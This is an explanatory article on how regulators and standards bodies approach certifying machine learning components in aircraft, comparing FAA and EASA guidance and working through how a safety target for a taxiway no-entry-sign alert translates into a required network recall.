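# Metrics for approving machine learning in aircraft: accuracy, timing, repeatability, resiliency, integrity and calibrated confidence

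## How aircraft systems are approved, and what the seven measures mean

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Aircraft makers are interested in it mostly for jobs that hand-written rules handle badly, such as finding a runway in a camera image. The usual model is a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. A training program adjusts the constants in this chain, called parameters or weights, until the outputs match the examples well enough.

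A new aircraft design cannot enter service until a regulator certifies it. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union, and both expect the maker to supply the evidence. It is hard to decide what should count as evidence for a learned component, which is a part of an aircraft system that contains a trained model, its pre- and post-processing and the hardware it runs on. The seven candidate measures are learning time, recall response, accuracy, repeatability, resiliency, integrity and confidence.

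### Hazards, targets and levels of rigour

Approval starts from what can go wrong. Engineers go through the functions of the aircraft, ask what would follow if each one failed or misled the crew, and grade the effect by severity. The grade sets a safety target, which is the highest acceptable average probability of that failure per flight hour or per flight. It also sets a development assurance level, the rigour that the maker must apply in developing the component. The Air Current describes the levels as running from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. For large passenger aircraft, FAA and EASA guidance pairs the grades with these figures:

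| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Safety target, per flight hour | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin | None that the maker must calculate | D |
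| No safety effect | None | None | E |

Small aeroplanes get looser figures.

Suppose a camera in the nose of an airliner films the runway, a neural network searches each picture for obstacles, and a warning sounds in the cockpit when it finds one. The network is a frozen model, meaning its parameters do not change once it enters service. The severity of a missed obstacle depends almost entirely on the rest of the system. If two pilots are watching the runway and treat the warning as an extra, a miss does little harm. If automatic brakes depend on the detector and nobody is watching, a miss at take-off speed could kill everyone on board. A false warning is also a hazard, since it may make the crew abandon a safe take-off. The same network, with the same test scores, can therefore have to meet very different requirements in different aircraft.

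Approval uses both a target and a level because hardware and software fail differently. Pumps and circuit boards wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Ordinary software makes the same error every time it receives the input that triggers it, and nobody has a convincing way to assign a failure rate to such errors. Aviation practice therefore gives software no failure rate and relies on rigorous development to keep errors out. A learned component fits neither approach well, because it is expected to get some share of pictures wrong however carefully its makers worked.

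*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, equivalent to one fatality in roughly 25,000 years of daily flights. It also reports that the best computer vision algorithm is right 97.0 percent of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because a misread picture does not necessarily cause a crash and a camera gets many pictures of the same obstacle. Still, three errors in a hundred is far from one in a billion, and someone has to show how a system built on such an algorithm can meet the stricter rate.

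### What DO-178C asks, and why learned models fit it badly

The accepted way to get ordinary airborne software approved is to follow DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the American body RTCA and issued by its European counterpart, EUROCAE, as ED-12C. The standard mostly covers how the maker works. The maker writes down what the software must do, refines those requirements until a programmer can code them, and keeps a record that links every requirement to the code that fulfils it and every line of code back to a requirement. The maker then tests the software, and each test must give the same result every time, no matter who runs it.

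For example, a requirement might be that a horn sounds if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down. The code is a single conditional statement, which a few tests can cover. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If a line of code never runs in any test, the tests or the requirements are incomplete, or the program contains code that no requirement calls for. The standard catches much unintended behaviour by checking for such lines.

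A complete requirement for the obstacle detector is hard to write. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) discuss the similar case of a runway in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse. No text or conventional model can describe every way a runway may look to a camera, given all the variations in weather, light and sensor quirks. Developers instead use very large numbers of images and assume that these will fill in what the written requirements leave out. The maker then has to describe the operating domain, which is the declared set of conditions in which the component is meant to work, and show that the images represent it properly. Any condition missing from the images is also missing from the requirements, and is harder to notice than an omission in a written requirement.

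Traceability is a bigger problem. Pham (2023), in *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA*, shows that the code that runs a neural network is about a dozen lines long, with three nested loops that multiply, add and apply a simple function. DO-178C can confirm that this code computes the network correctly. But nearly the same code would run a network that detects obstacles and one that detects cats, because the parameters determine what a network detects. Pham points out that DO-178C cannot verify that the parameters satisfy the functional requirements.

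Test coverage, the check that caught stray code in the horn example, also stops working for neural networks. Processing a single picture of an empty runway runs practically all of the code. According to slides from the avionics company Collins Aerospace (2023), 100 percent coverage of a neural network is too easy to reach and reveals neither unintended behaviour nor insufficient data.

A frozen model is a fixed function, so with the same arithmetic on the same hardware it should give the same output for the same picture. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, written mainly with air traffic systems in mind, makes the common complaint that current practice demands repeatable, deterministic results, which many learning systems do not give. This is a fair worry about a model that keeps learning, but it seems overstated for frozen models, and the plan assumes a model that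 has stopped learning before deployment. The plan's other objection is stronger, because DO-178C expects comprehensive tests over typical ranges of input, and nobody can list the typical range of all camera pictures.

European rules require, roughly, that a system perform its intended function safely under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. Vidot and colleagues expect that wording to stay the same for models that learn only before installation. There is no accepted way yet to show that such a model meets the requirement. Industry has meanwhile narrowed the problem to systems that do not learn in service. *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), by an Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute group that included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, concluded that these would be the first used in commercial aviation. The first version of ARP6983/ED-324, a draft international standard for learned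 components, also covers only such systems.

### The seven measures on one detector

Learning time is the time or data that a model needs to reach a stated performance, either in training or while adapting in use. The frozen obstacle detector does all its learning on the ground, so its learning time affects the maker's budget far more than it affects passengers.

Recall response covers the detector's response time and its recall. Response time is the time between a picture arriving and a usable warning. The worst case matters as well as the average, because an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers 35 metres in half a second. Recall is the share of the obstacles present that the detector finds.

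Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the output is correct. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 pictures, 40 of which contain an obstacle, and it misses 20 obstacles and raises 10 false alarms. Its accuracy is 97 percent, but its recall, the share of obstacles it detects, is 50 percent.

Repeatability is how closely results agree when someone repeats a run, test or training process under the same stated conditions. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) uses a narrower definition from the science of measurement, the precision of repeated measurements over a short period with the same operator, place and equipment. It would express this precision as a standard deviation. It uses a separate term, reproducibility, for remaking a whole model from the same data and process.

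Reliability is easy to confuse with repeatability but is much more demanding. The European Defence Agency defines it as consistent intended behaviour that gives correct results throughout operation. A detector that misses the same grey van on every run is repeatable but not reliable. To assess reliability, the agency proposes checking the model's performance on data like the training data and on data that differs somewhat, its ability to recognise data that differs a lot, the quality of its estimates of its own certainty, and its resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered.

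Resiliency is how much of its performance a system keeps when its inputs degrade or faults occur, and how quickly it recovers. For a system that gives warnings, the cause might be rain on the lens or a processor restart. The European Defence Agency also splits this measure in two, calling the performance kept "robustness" and the speed of recovery "resilience", which it measures as mean time to recovery. Vidot and colleagues use "resiliency" differently, to mean monitoring a deployed system for errors and tolerating its faults.

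Integrity is how far the crew can trust that an output won't be dangerously wrong without a timely warning. A detector that shuts down and lights a "camera unavailable" lamp is a nuisance, but the crew knows it has failed. A detector has an integrity problem if it keeps reporting a clear runway when there is a truck on it. One way to catch this is a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the component's inputs or outputs in operation.

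The detector's confidence is a score between 0 and 1 that expresses how certain it is of each answer. The detector is calibrated if these scores match how often it is right, so that answers scored 0.9 are correct about nine times in ten. Without calibration, the score can't be read as the probability that an answer is correct.

### Where the list comes from

The full set of seven measures has no known single author. Its closest precursor is a list of five "NN Metrics" in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), a report from two NASA research centres. The five are learning time, recall response time, accuracy, repeatability and "robustness in the face of failures". The last looks like an early version of resiliency, but the list does not include integrity or confidence.

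The list has no definitions or limits, but the project behind it explains much of its meaning. NASA was preparing to fly neural networks in the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter. Broderick (1997), in *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, had already argued that the neural controller planned for that aircraft needed a new framework for verification, because people develop neural networks so differently from conventional software. The design that Mackall and colleagues describe used two kinds of network. A pre-trained network modelled how the healthy aircraft behaves. An online network learned during flight how damage, such as a stuck rudder, had changed that behaviour, so that the controls could compensate.

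Learning time affected safety for the online network because, until the network adapted, the pilot was flying a damaged aircraft with controls tuned for an intact one. The test plan therefore includes a check of the time to adapt, and notes that pre-trained networks do not adapt. Williams-Hayes, Burken and colleagues report that in 2006 a neural network on NASA's NF-15B learned in real time during flight while engineers injected failures. Learning time lost most of its importance for safety with the move to frozen models, but it remains on the list of measures.

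Confidence appears in the same line of research, though not in the list. NASA engineers built tools that used Bayesian statistics during flight to compute an interval of likely error around a neural controller's signals. This work may have led to confidence being included in the later set of seven, but this is not established.

### Three ambiguous terms

Pham warned in 2023 that machine learning terms "are not even uniformly defined", and gave the example of "uncertainty" in training, which an engineer would call error. The definitions of three of the seven measures vary enough to disrupt an argument about evidence.

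In 2002, "recall response time" almost certainly meant how quickly a trained network gives its answer. Writers on neural networks used to call the use of a trained network its recall phase, because they thought of the network as a store of patterns. Tech Briefs describes the aim of the F-15 project's first phase as a pre-trained network to "store and recall" data. Today most machine-learning engineers take "recall" to mean a rate of detection, and the shorter phrase "recall response" leaves out "time", the word that would have made the meaning clear. Improving the detection rate can slow the answer. For example, a detector that waits for three more pictures before deciding may find more obstacles but report them later.

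"Integrity" may refer to data, software or outputs. The European Defence Agency uses "data integrity" to mean that data stay unaltered and uncorrupted through collection, storage and processing. A checksum can test for this in a data set or a model's file, but a file that passes can still hold a network that misses grey vans. The title of DO-278A, the counterpart of DO-178C for ground-based air traffic systems, includes the phrase "Software Integrity Assurance", in which "integrity" refers to rigour in development. *The Benefit of AI/ML* (2021), a set of industry slides for an FAA advisory committee, uses the word in the sense that matters most to a pilot. It raises the idea of a built-in "integrity monitor" that alerts the operator when a product no longer meets its performance standard.

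"Confidence" can mean the model's score for one answer, a statistical statement about a test, or a regulator's assurance that the evidence is good enough. The FAA plan uses the last sense when it explains "learning assurance" as confidence and evidence that a learned algorithm meets its requirements. All three senses can apply to the obstacle detector. The network might give a shadow a score of 0.99. If the detector found 98 of 100 obstacles in a test, its recall would lie between about 93 and 99.8 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided the test resembles service. A regulator might still have no confidence in either number if the maker took every test picture in sunshine.

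## What regulators and draft standards ask developers to measure

Neither the FAA nor EASA uses the list of seven measures. The FAA's research plan lists six factors for evaluating an algorithm: accuracy, consistency, reliability, stability, resiliency and recoverability. Accuracy and resiliency are on both lists. Consistency is presumably close to repeatability, and recoverability, the ability to return to normal after a fault, is part of resiliency. None of the six measures learning time, response time, integrity or the model's own confidence. The plan is also only for research, while a company with a detector to certify needs to know what evidence the FAA will accept now.

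### The FAA settles the evidence project by project

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* offers principles rather than a checklist. The agency writes that the types of evidence needed are "not predetermined", because the techniques and their uses may vary too much for a single guideline. It expects its existing rules to be adequate for frozen models. The applicant must show that the system performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure are acceptable. The FAA and the applicant use an issue paper, which applies only to that project, to work out how to show this.

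The FAA accepts that traceability breaks down at a neural network's weights. It suggests extensive stress tests of the component, then more tests in the system and in the whole aircraft. Developers would have to rely heavily on these tests because the usual analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and trace the consequences of each, works badly when nobody can identify the anomalous behaviour beforehand.

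The FAA gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health and might work better for some ethnicities than for others. Its designer would have to show that it works across the whole community of pilots, which an overall accuracy figure can't do. An overall figure also wouldn't show that an obstacle detector does well by day and badly at night.

The FAA also distinguishes "learned AI", its name for frozen models, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. A maker can assess learned AI once, as part of the design. If the maker retrains the model on data from service, the new version has to go through assurance again, which limits how often the maker can update it. Learning AI has no fixed version to assess, so assurance would have to cover the learning itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and thinks it may need new rules, for instance on active performance monitoring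 or recurrent certification.

Industry had already raised the problem in 2021, in slides for an FAA advisory committee. The slides describe a product that falls short of a 95 percent performance standard when new but passes it after learning in use. The presenters asked whether such a product could get any accommodation, and in how many representative environments it would have to improve. Learning time would matter a great deal, because people would be flying with a below-standard product until it improved. The FAA does not have to answer these questions yet because it is starting with frozen models, which do not learn in use.

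More specific demands have come up in the FAA's meetings with industry. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, list six characteristics of a trained model that the agency has described there:

- **Precision:** how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model outputs, both inside its operating domain and outside it.
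- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- **Level of confidence:** a quantitative assessment of how good a calculated output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when something disturbs the input.
- **Data completeness:** whether the modelling data cover all the valid inputs.

The FAA expects applicants to turn these metrics into requirements for their own system and then show that the deployed system meets them, but it does not supply the required values.

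Some of the definitions are awkward. "Precision" here is close to what most people call accuracy, whereas machine-learning engineers use the word for the share of alarms that are genuine. The definition of behaviour is stranger, because it counts any output inside the operating domain as "intended" and any output outside it as "unintended". A missed truck on a clear day would therefore be intended behaviour, and the miss would have to be counted under expected error instead. None of the six covers response time, recovery after a fault or a timely warning. Perhaps the FAA expects ordinary system requirements to handle those, since they apply to a learned component as to any other equipment.

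### EASA starts from general objectives

EASA, by contrast, wrote general guidance before approving any machine learning system. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024, covers two levels of AI. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it works with a person and may take some actions under that person's oversight. These levels describe how authority is shared and are separate from the development assurance level. EASA calls the paper a first set of usable objectives, not definitive or detailed guidance, but may still refer to it in a certification project's formal documents.

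The central idea is learning assurance, which EASA defines as the planned and systematic work of showing that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", with sufficient generalisation and robustness. Generalisation means performing well on inputs outside the training data. Robustness, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain it, covers small disturbances and noise in the input as well as adverse or unusual situations. The words "specified" and "sufficient" leave room for the applicant to propose the numbers.

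The applicant defines suitable performance metrics and checks the model against them on independent data that reflect operational conditions (objectives LM-02 and LM-05). The applicant must also supply quantifiable generalisation bounds, meaning limits on how much worse the model could do in service than in testing (objective LM-04).

A simple version of such a bound shows how much the objective leaves open. Suppose a maker tests a frozen detector on *n* pictures, drawn independently from the same conditions that the aircraft will meet. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives, with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

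true error rate ≤ test error rate + √( ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n* )

With 10,000 pictures and 95 percent confidence (*δ* = 0.05), the last term is about 0.012. A detector that got 3 percent of the test pictures wrong would get at most about 4.2 percent wrong in service. This quantified bound arguably satisfies the wording of LM-04, but it is useless to a maker who has to show an error rate of one in ten thousand, because shrinking the margin to that size with this formula would take about 150 million pictures. Sharper methods need far fewer pictures when errors are rare. But all these methods depend on the test pictures resembling those seen in service, which is the hardest part to establish.

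*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA does not specify tools or processes for achieving its objectives. EASA has backed research to narrow this gap, notably the MLEAP project on generalisation, data and robustness.

Some of EASA's other demands concern repeatability. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much smaller avionics hardware, which can change its outputs slightly. Objective LM-06 therefore requires the applicant to document every such change and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. The applicant should also record the path from raw data to finished model, so that an auditor can tell which data and training set-up produced the version on the aircraft. Developers can then repeat the training, though they can't tell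 from the record alone how similar the second model would be.

EASA currently does not accept learned components at assurance levels A or B. It also does not let a developer claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

### From concept paper to proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to its full title, given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it covers detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act.

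In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA says the proposal would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. Organisations would also have to declare an operating domain for each system and ensure that the training, validation and test data sets represent it accurately and are independent of one another. They would verify performance and robustness before approval and monitor the system continuously afterwards. The proposal rules out learning during operations, but a maker could retrain offline and introduce the new model through a controlled change process. At first, EASA would also limit how critical the system's function may be.

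EASA's account gives no target value for any of these indicators, but it gives monitoring a bigger role than a one-off test campaign would. A requirement to "detect deviations" in service could mean tracking performance across a fleet or catching a failure during a flight. A monthly count of missed obstacles across a fleet may reveal that a detector is getting worse, perhaps because airports have started using a new kind of vehicle. But that count can't help a crew whose runway is blocked now, because they need a runtime monitor that works within seconds.

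The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that an AI system may stop answering when it reaches the limits of its operating domain, or make up an answer without disclosing this to the user. Making up an answer is a failure of integrity, and the crew cannot detect it from an accuracy score. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for cockpit use. Regulators would exclude many neural networks if they applied that view strictly.

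EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, advanced automation, where the person may be far away or absent. Integrity is much more important there because there may be nobody on board to question a wrong output.

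*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, describes two ideas that affect measurement. The first is to use the declared operating domain as a substitute for traceability. The maker can't trace an output to a written rule, but can show that it arose in conditions the system was built to handle. The second is a "net safety benefit". On the blogger's account, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, within limits and never for catastrophic failures. If EASA adopts this, a measured improvement in safety would reduce the rigour required of makers, so they would have a strong incentive to choose a measure that makes the improvement look large.

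In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants whether their validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how it connects to the safety assessment. It also suggests asking how they verified performance, generalisation and robustness, and how anyone will notice degraded performance or drifting data after deployment. The paper does not specify what answers would be acceptable.

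The rules are unfinished. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments on the first proposal closed in March, and as of 10 September EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal.

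### The draft industry standard

Regulators usually leave much of the detail to industry standards, as they did with DO-178C. The candidate standard for learned components is ARP6983/ED-324, from a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE set up in 2019. The committee first described the problems in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988. One concern was that makers describe learned components with probabilities and then connect them to conventional systems that assume deterministic behaviour. The safety analysis and operational monitoring must then cover the resulting uncertainty.

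The first issue of the standard covers only frozen models that learned from labelled examples, at assurance level C or below, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting. The committee has left information security and human factors for later, and plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue.

The committee defines safety in machine learning as performance at thresholds and an accepted amount of error. The applicant's system-level requirements guide what that performance must be. The slides also describe a deployed model as simply software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This makes sense for a detector that is expected to miss some obstacles if "correct" means that it meets its requirement. A detector with a 2 percent miss rate would then be correct when the requirement allows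 2 percent. On that reading, whoever writes the requirement decides what counts as correct, and the strictness of the standard depends on the error rate they allow.

The first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments from August to mid-September. At that time the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but warned that the schedule could change. June has passed, and it is unclear whether the standard has been published.

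Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both regulators had reservations about the draft. EASA worried mainly that it would arrive too late to support the European rules. The FAA objected that it emphasized the development process over evaluation of the finished product.

### How the two approaches compare

The FAA's objection reflects the main difference between the regulators. EASA wants evidence about the data and the training as well as the model, while the FAA is most interested in the model that will fly. A careful process can still produce a bad detector, which only testing will reveal. But a test set can have the same gaps as the training set, and an audit of how the maker collected the pictures may find gaps that no test score would reveal.

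In practice, the FAA and EASA have both started with frozen models in less critical functions. The FAA's first agreed method of compliance, for example, covers a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, at assurance level D. The table compares the seven measures with the closest terms and demands in the FAA and EASA material described above.

| Measure | FAA | EASA | Numerical threshold |
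|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | No measure; learning in service is a research topic | No measure; the proposal bars learning in service | None |
| Recall response | "Expected error" can include missed detections; no timing measure | Performance metrics that the applicant defines | None |
| Accuracy | "Precision" and "expected error" | Performance metrics, checked on independent data | None |
| Repeatability | "Consistency" in the research plan | Traceable training; checks on conversion to aircraft hardware | None |
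| Resiliency | "Sensitivity"; stress tests; "recoverability" in the research plan | "Robustness" | None |
| Integrity | Behaviour outside the operating domain; monitoring in service | Detection of deviations in service | None |
| Confidence | "Level of confidence" | "Uncertainty in outcomes", as a challenge to address | None |

Accuracy and resistance to disturbed inputs get the most attention, and machine-learning researchers already know how to test them. Response time and timely warnings get less attention, although a crew would depend on both.

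### Who should set the numbers

The best reason to leave thresholds to the applicant is that no single number would suit every use. A rule that every detector must find 99 percent of obstacles would be needlessly strict for a supplementary warning, far too lax for automatic brakes with nobody watching, and inapplicable to a network that recommends altitudes. A fixed recall for neural networks would also break with how aviation regulators set numbers. They set limits based on the effect on the aircraft, such as one in a billion for catastrophic failures, and let the maker work out what each part must achieve.

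Regulators also have little experience with machine learning in aircraft, so a threshold written today might be based on two or three unusual projects and then bind everyone else for years. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, one industry figure contrasts the FAA's method of building from concrete examples with trying to regulate every possibility up front. Another argues for verifying each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses.

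However, an applicant who proposes the metric, the test data and the pass mark has a lot of freedom to make a weak system look good. The detector that was 97 percent accurate but missed half the obstacles would score well if its maker had proposed accuracy as the metric. A competent regulator would object, but it would have to argue the point again on each project. Two regulators might also decide similar cases differently, and the maker would then pay for certification twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues want more detailed public guidance for common uses, so that applicants know what to expect.

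Leaving acceptable methods undefined causes problems even for honest applicants. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about these methods is a barrier to bringing products to market. Neogi (2024) goes further in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA talk to an FAA meeting, arguing that without appropriate assurance methods, development becomes uneconomically expensive, adoption slows, and the industry takes on risks that it can neither know nor manage. Neogi treats the question of what counts as sufficient evidence as central to the problem.

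NASA (2023) raised the questions of how large and representative a training set must be, how to weigh accuracy against generalisation, and what makes a specification precise enough to act on. The slides recommend starting with research uses, such as finding patterns in large data sets, and then moving to functions that have clear requirements, a way to check the output and a way to intervene when it is wrong. These conditions set no numerical threshold, but they would screen out some bad proposals before anyone had to debate one. The obstacle detector would probably meet them if two pilots were watching the runway, but would struggle to if nobody was.

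The critics are right about the method of measurement, but probably wrong about the required miss rate. Regulators could leave that rate to each system's safety assessment and still fix the rules for demonstrating it. They could set the confidence level required for statistical claims, require separate results for night and rain, and make developers commit to their metrics before seeing the test results. These rules would not stop a developer from choosing too high a miss rate. To prevent that, regulators need a way to check the rate against the safety target for the whole aircraft, and engineers still dispute whether it makes sense to assign software a failure probability at all.

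## Deriving a performance target from a safety target

Engineers can work out how often a learned component is allowed to fail before they train it. They start from the safety target for a hazard, divide it among the parts of the system that could cause the hazard, and convert the learned component's share into a performance target for the model inside. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft emergency braking system and finds that the network needs a recall of only 90 percent, which looks surprisingly low for a safety function. The figure depends on an assumption about how misses are distributed that does not hold for real images. It also depends on assigning a failure probability to software, which people in aviation have traditionally refused to do.

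### The braking system and its hazard

The system warns pilots who are about to taxi past a no-entry sign into a part of an airport that is closed to them, such as a one-way taxiway entered from the wrong end. A forward-facing camera films the route, and a neural network checks each picture for a sign. A fixed rule confirms a sign if enough pictures in a group of twelve show one, and a controller then sends an alert to the cockpit. The number twelve is based on how long the system has to detect a sign while the aircraft can still stop safely.

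The system could also brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the alert. Pilots still have to look out for the signs, so the alert is extra protection in case something distracts them. Its failure therefore counts as MINOR.

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) assessed an earlier version of the system, and Pai keeps its severity grade and main figures. The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), which covers small aeroplanes, sets the target for a MINOR hazard at 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Makers of large aeroplanes do not have to calculate a figure for minor failures.

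### Dividing the target

Safety engineers divide a target using a fault tree, a diagram with the hazard at the top and the failures that could cause it branching out below. The alert can malfunction by sounding when there is no sign or by staying silent when there is one. The cause might be a hardware fault, or it might lie in the cockpit warning system, the controller or the learned component. Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, but Pai reclassifies it as a malfunction because an alert can be missing while all the equipment is on and available.

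The share for signs the learned component misses is 4 in 10,000 per flight. At 1 in 1,000 per hour, a four-hour flight would allow 4 in 1,000 for the whole hazard, so the share for missed signs is about a tenth of the total. Pai then halves this share to 2 in 10,000, assuming that an aircraft meets two no-entry signs on an average flight. The paper gives this figure per flight, or per taxi operation, but the division only makes sense if the result is the chance of missing one sign, and the next calculation is for a single sign.

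The assumed number of signs matters as much as the network's performance. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a working group that included Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, gives the example of a car that has to recognise pedestrians and other obstacles. If the car gets one in 1,000 wrong, it fails about 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, but 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one every hour. Likewise, an aircraft that passed ten no-entry signs on its way to the runway would have five times the exposure that the braking analysis allows for.

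Fault trees normally have no entries for errors in conventional software, and Pai's tree has none for the code in the controller and the cockpit warning system. But it does include an entry, with a probability, for the neural network's misses. This difference needs a justification because the network also runs as software.

### What failure probability means for a frozen model

A frozen model always gives the same answer to the same picture. The element of chance lies in the pictures, because nobody knows which one the camera will deliver next, although some kinds arrive more often than others. Pai therefore defines the failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the model answers wrongly:

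P(failure) = Σ *e*(*x*) · P(*x*), over all possible inputs *x*

Here P(*x*) is the probability of input *x*, and *e*(*x*) is 1 if the model's answer to *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Suppose a camera can take only four pictures, which occur 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent of the time, and the network is wrong only about the rarest one. Its failure probability is 2 percent. At an airport where that picture occurs 20 percent of the time, the same network has a failure probability of 20 percent. Because failure probability depends on the operating conditions as well as the model, a manufacturer who quotes it has to state how often each condition in the operating domain occurs.

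A model's generalization error is its expected error on new inputs. Pai proves that for a yes-or-no classifier, this equals the failure probability if every wrong answer counts the same. On pictures that contain a sign, a wrong answer is a miss, so the failure probability is the miss rate, and recall is one minus the miss rate. Engineers can therefore convert a safety target into a target for recall, a standard machine-learning metric. The target is for recall rather than accuracy because accuracy also counts pictures without a sign.

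### From one sign to one picture

Let *p* be the share of pictures in which the network misses a sign that is there. In Pai's final design, the rule confirms a sign when at least six of the twelve pictures show it, so the component loses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of this is

P(sign lost) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12

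where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* pictures out of twelve. Setting the result to 2 in 10,000 and solving for *p* gives about 0.124, so the network could miss the sign in up to 12.4 percent of pictures. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent, which leaves some room for the error in estimating the rate from a limited test.

The paper lists ten numbered requirements, some of which restate others in a different form. They come down to these:

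| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Learned component | Lose a sign less than 2 times in 10,000, so detect it at least 99.98 percent of the time |
| Twelve-picture rule | Confirm a sign on six or more detections, reject it on seven or more misses |
| Network, per picture | Miss the sign at most 10 percent of the time |
| Network, on new inputs in general | Generalization error of at most 12.4 percent |
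| Network, in testing | Recall of at least 90 percent |
| Misses within a set of twelve | At most 18.7 percent |

Because the system gets twelve chances to see each sign, a network that misses the sign in one picture out of ten can be part of a component that misses only about one sign in 20,000. This partly closes the gap between the error rates of computer vision and those that aviation requires.

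The last requirement in the table, which limits misses to 18.7 percent in every set of twelve pictures, would be more useful as a warning level. The 18.7 percent is the average number of misses in twelve pictures plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve. A network that exactly met the 10 percent requirement would still exceed that limit in about one set out of nine, by having three or more misses (at least 25 percent).

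The threshold of six is a design choice. The network could miss only about 8 percent of pictures if the rule required seven detections, and about 17 percent if it required five. A maker with a weak network might therefore want to lower the threshold, but that also makes it easier to confirm a sign that is not there. If the network wrongly detected a sign in 10 percent of empty pictures, again independently, going from six detections to five would make false confirmations eight times as common. Pai's calculation leaves out false detections, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

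Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution and arrived at a threshold of five and a miss rate of up to 19 percent. Under the binomial formula above, a system with those values would lose a sign about 4 times in 10,000, twice the target for one sign.

The derivation also assumes that the camera is working, calibrated and steady, that pictures arrive uncorrupted and in order, that pre-processing adds nothing misleading, and that nothing nearby could be mistaken for a no-entry sign. Other parts of a safety assessment could deal with most of these assumptions. The assumption that misses are independent is a bigger problem, because Pai accepts that it is false.

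### Misses that come together

The camera takes all twelve pictures of the same sign within a short time, through the same lens and in the same light. The network has no memory of earlier pictures, so it will usually give similar answers when successive pictures are nearly alike. If low sun hides the sign in one picture, it will probably hide the sign in the next.

The following illustration is not in Pai's paper. It keeps the 10 percent miss rate and the rule of six detections out of twelve, and changes only how the misses are spread:

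| How the misses fall | Chance of losing a sign | Compared with the target of 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each picture | 5 in 100,000 | Passes by a factor of 4 |
| 1 sign in 100 missed in every picture, other misses independent | About 1 in 100 | Fails by a factor of 50 |
| All twelve pictures missed or none | 1 in 10 | Fails by a factor of 500 |

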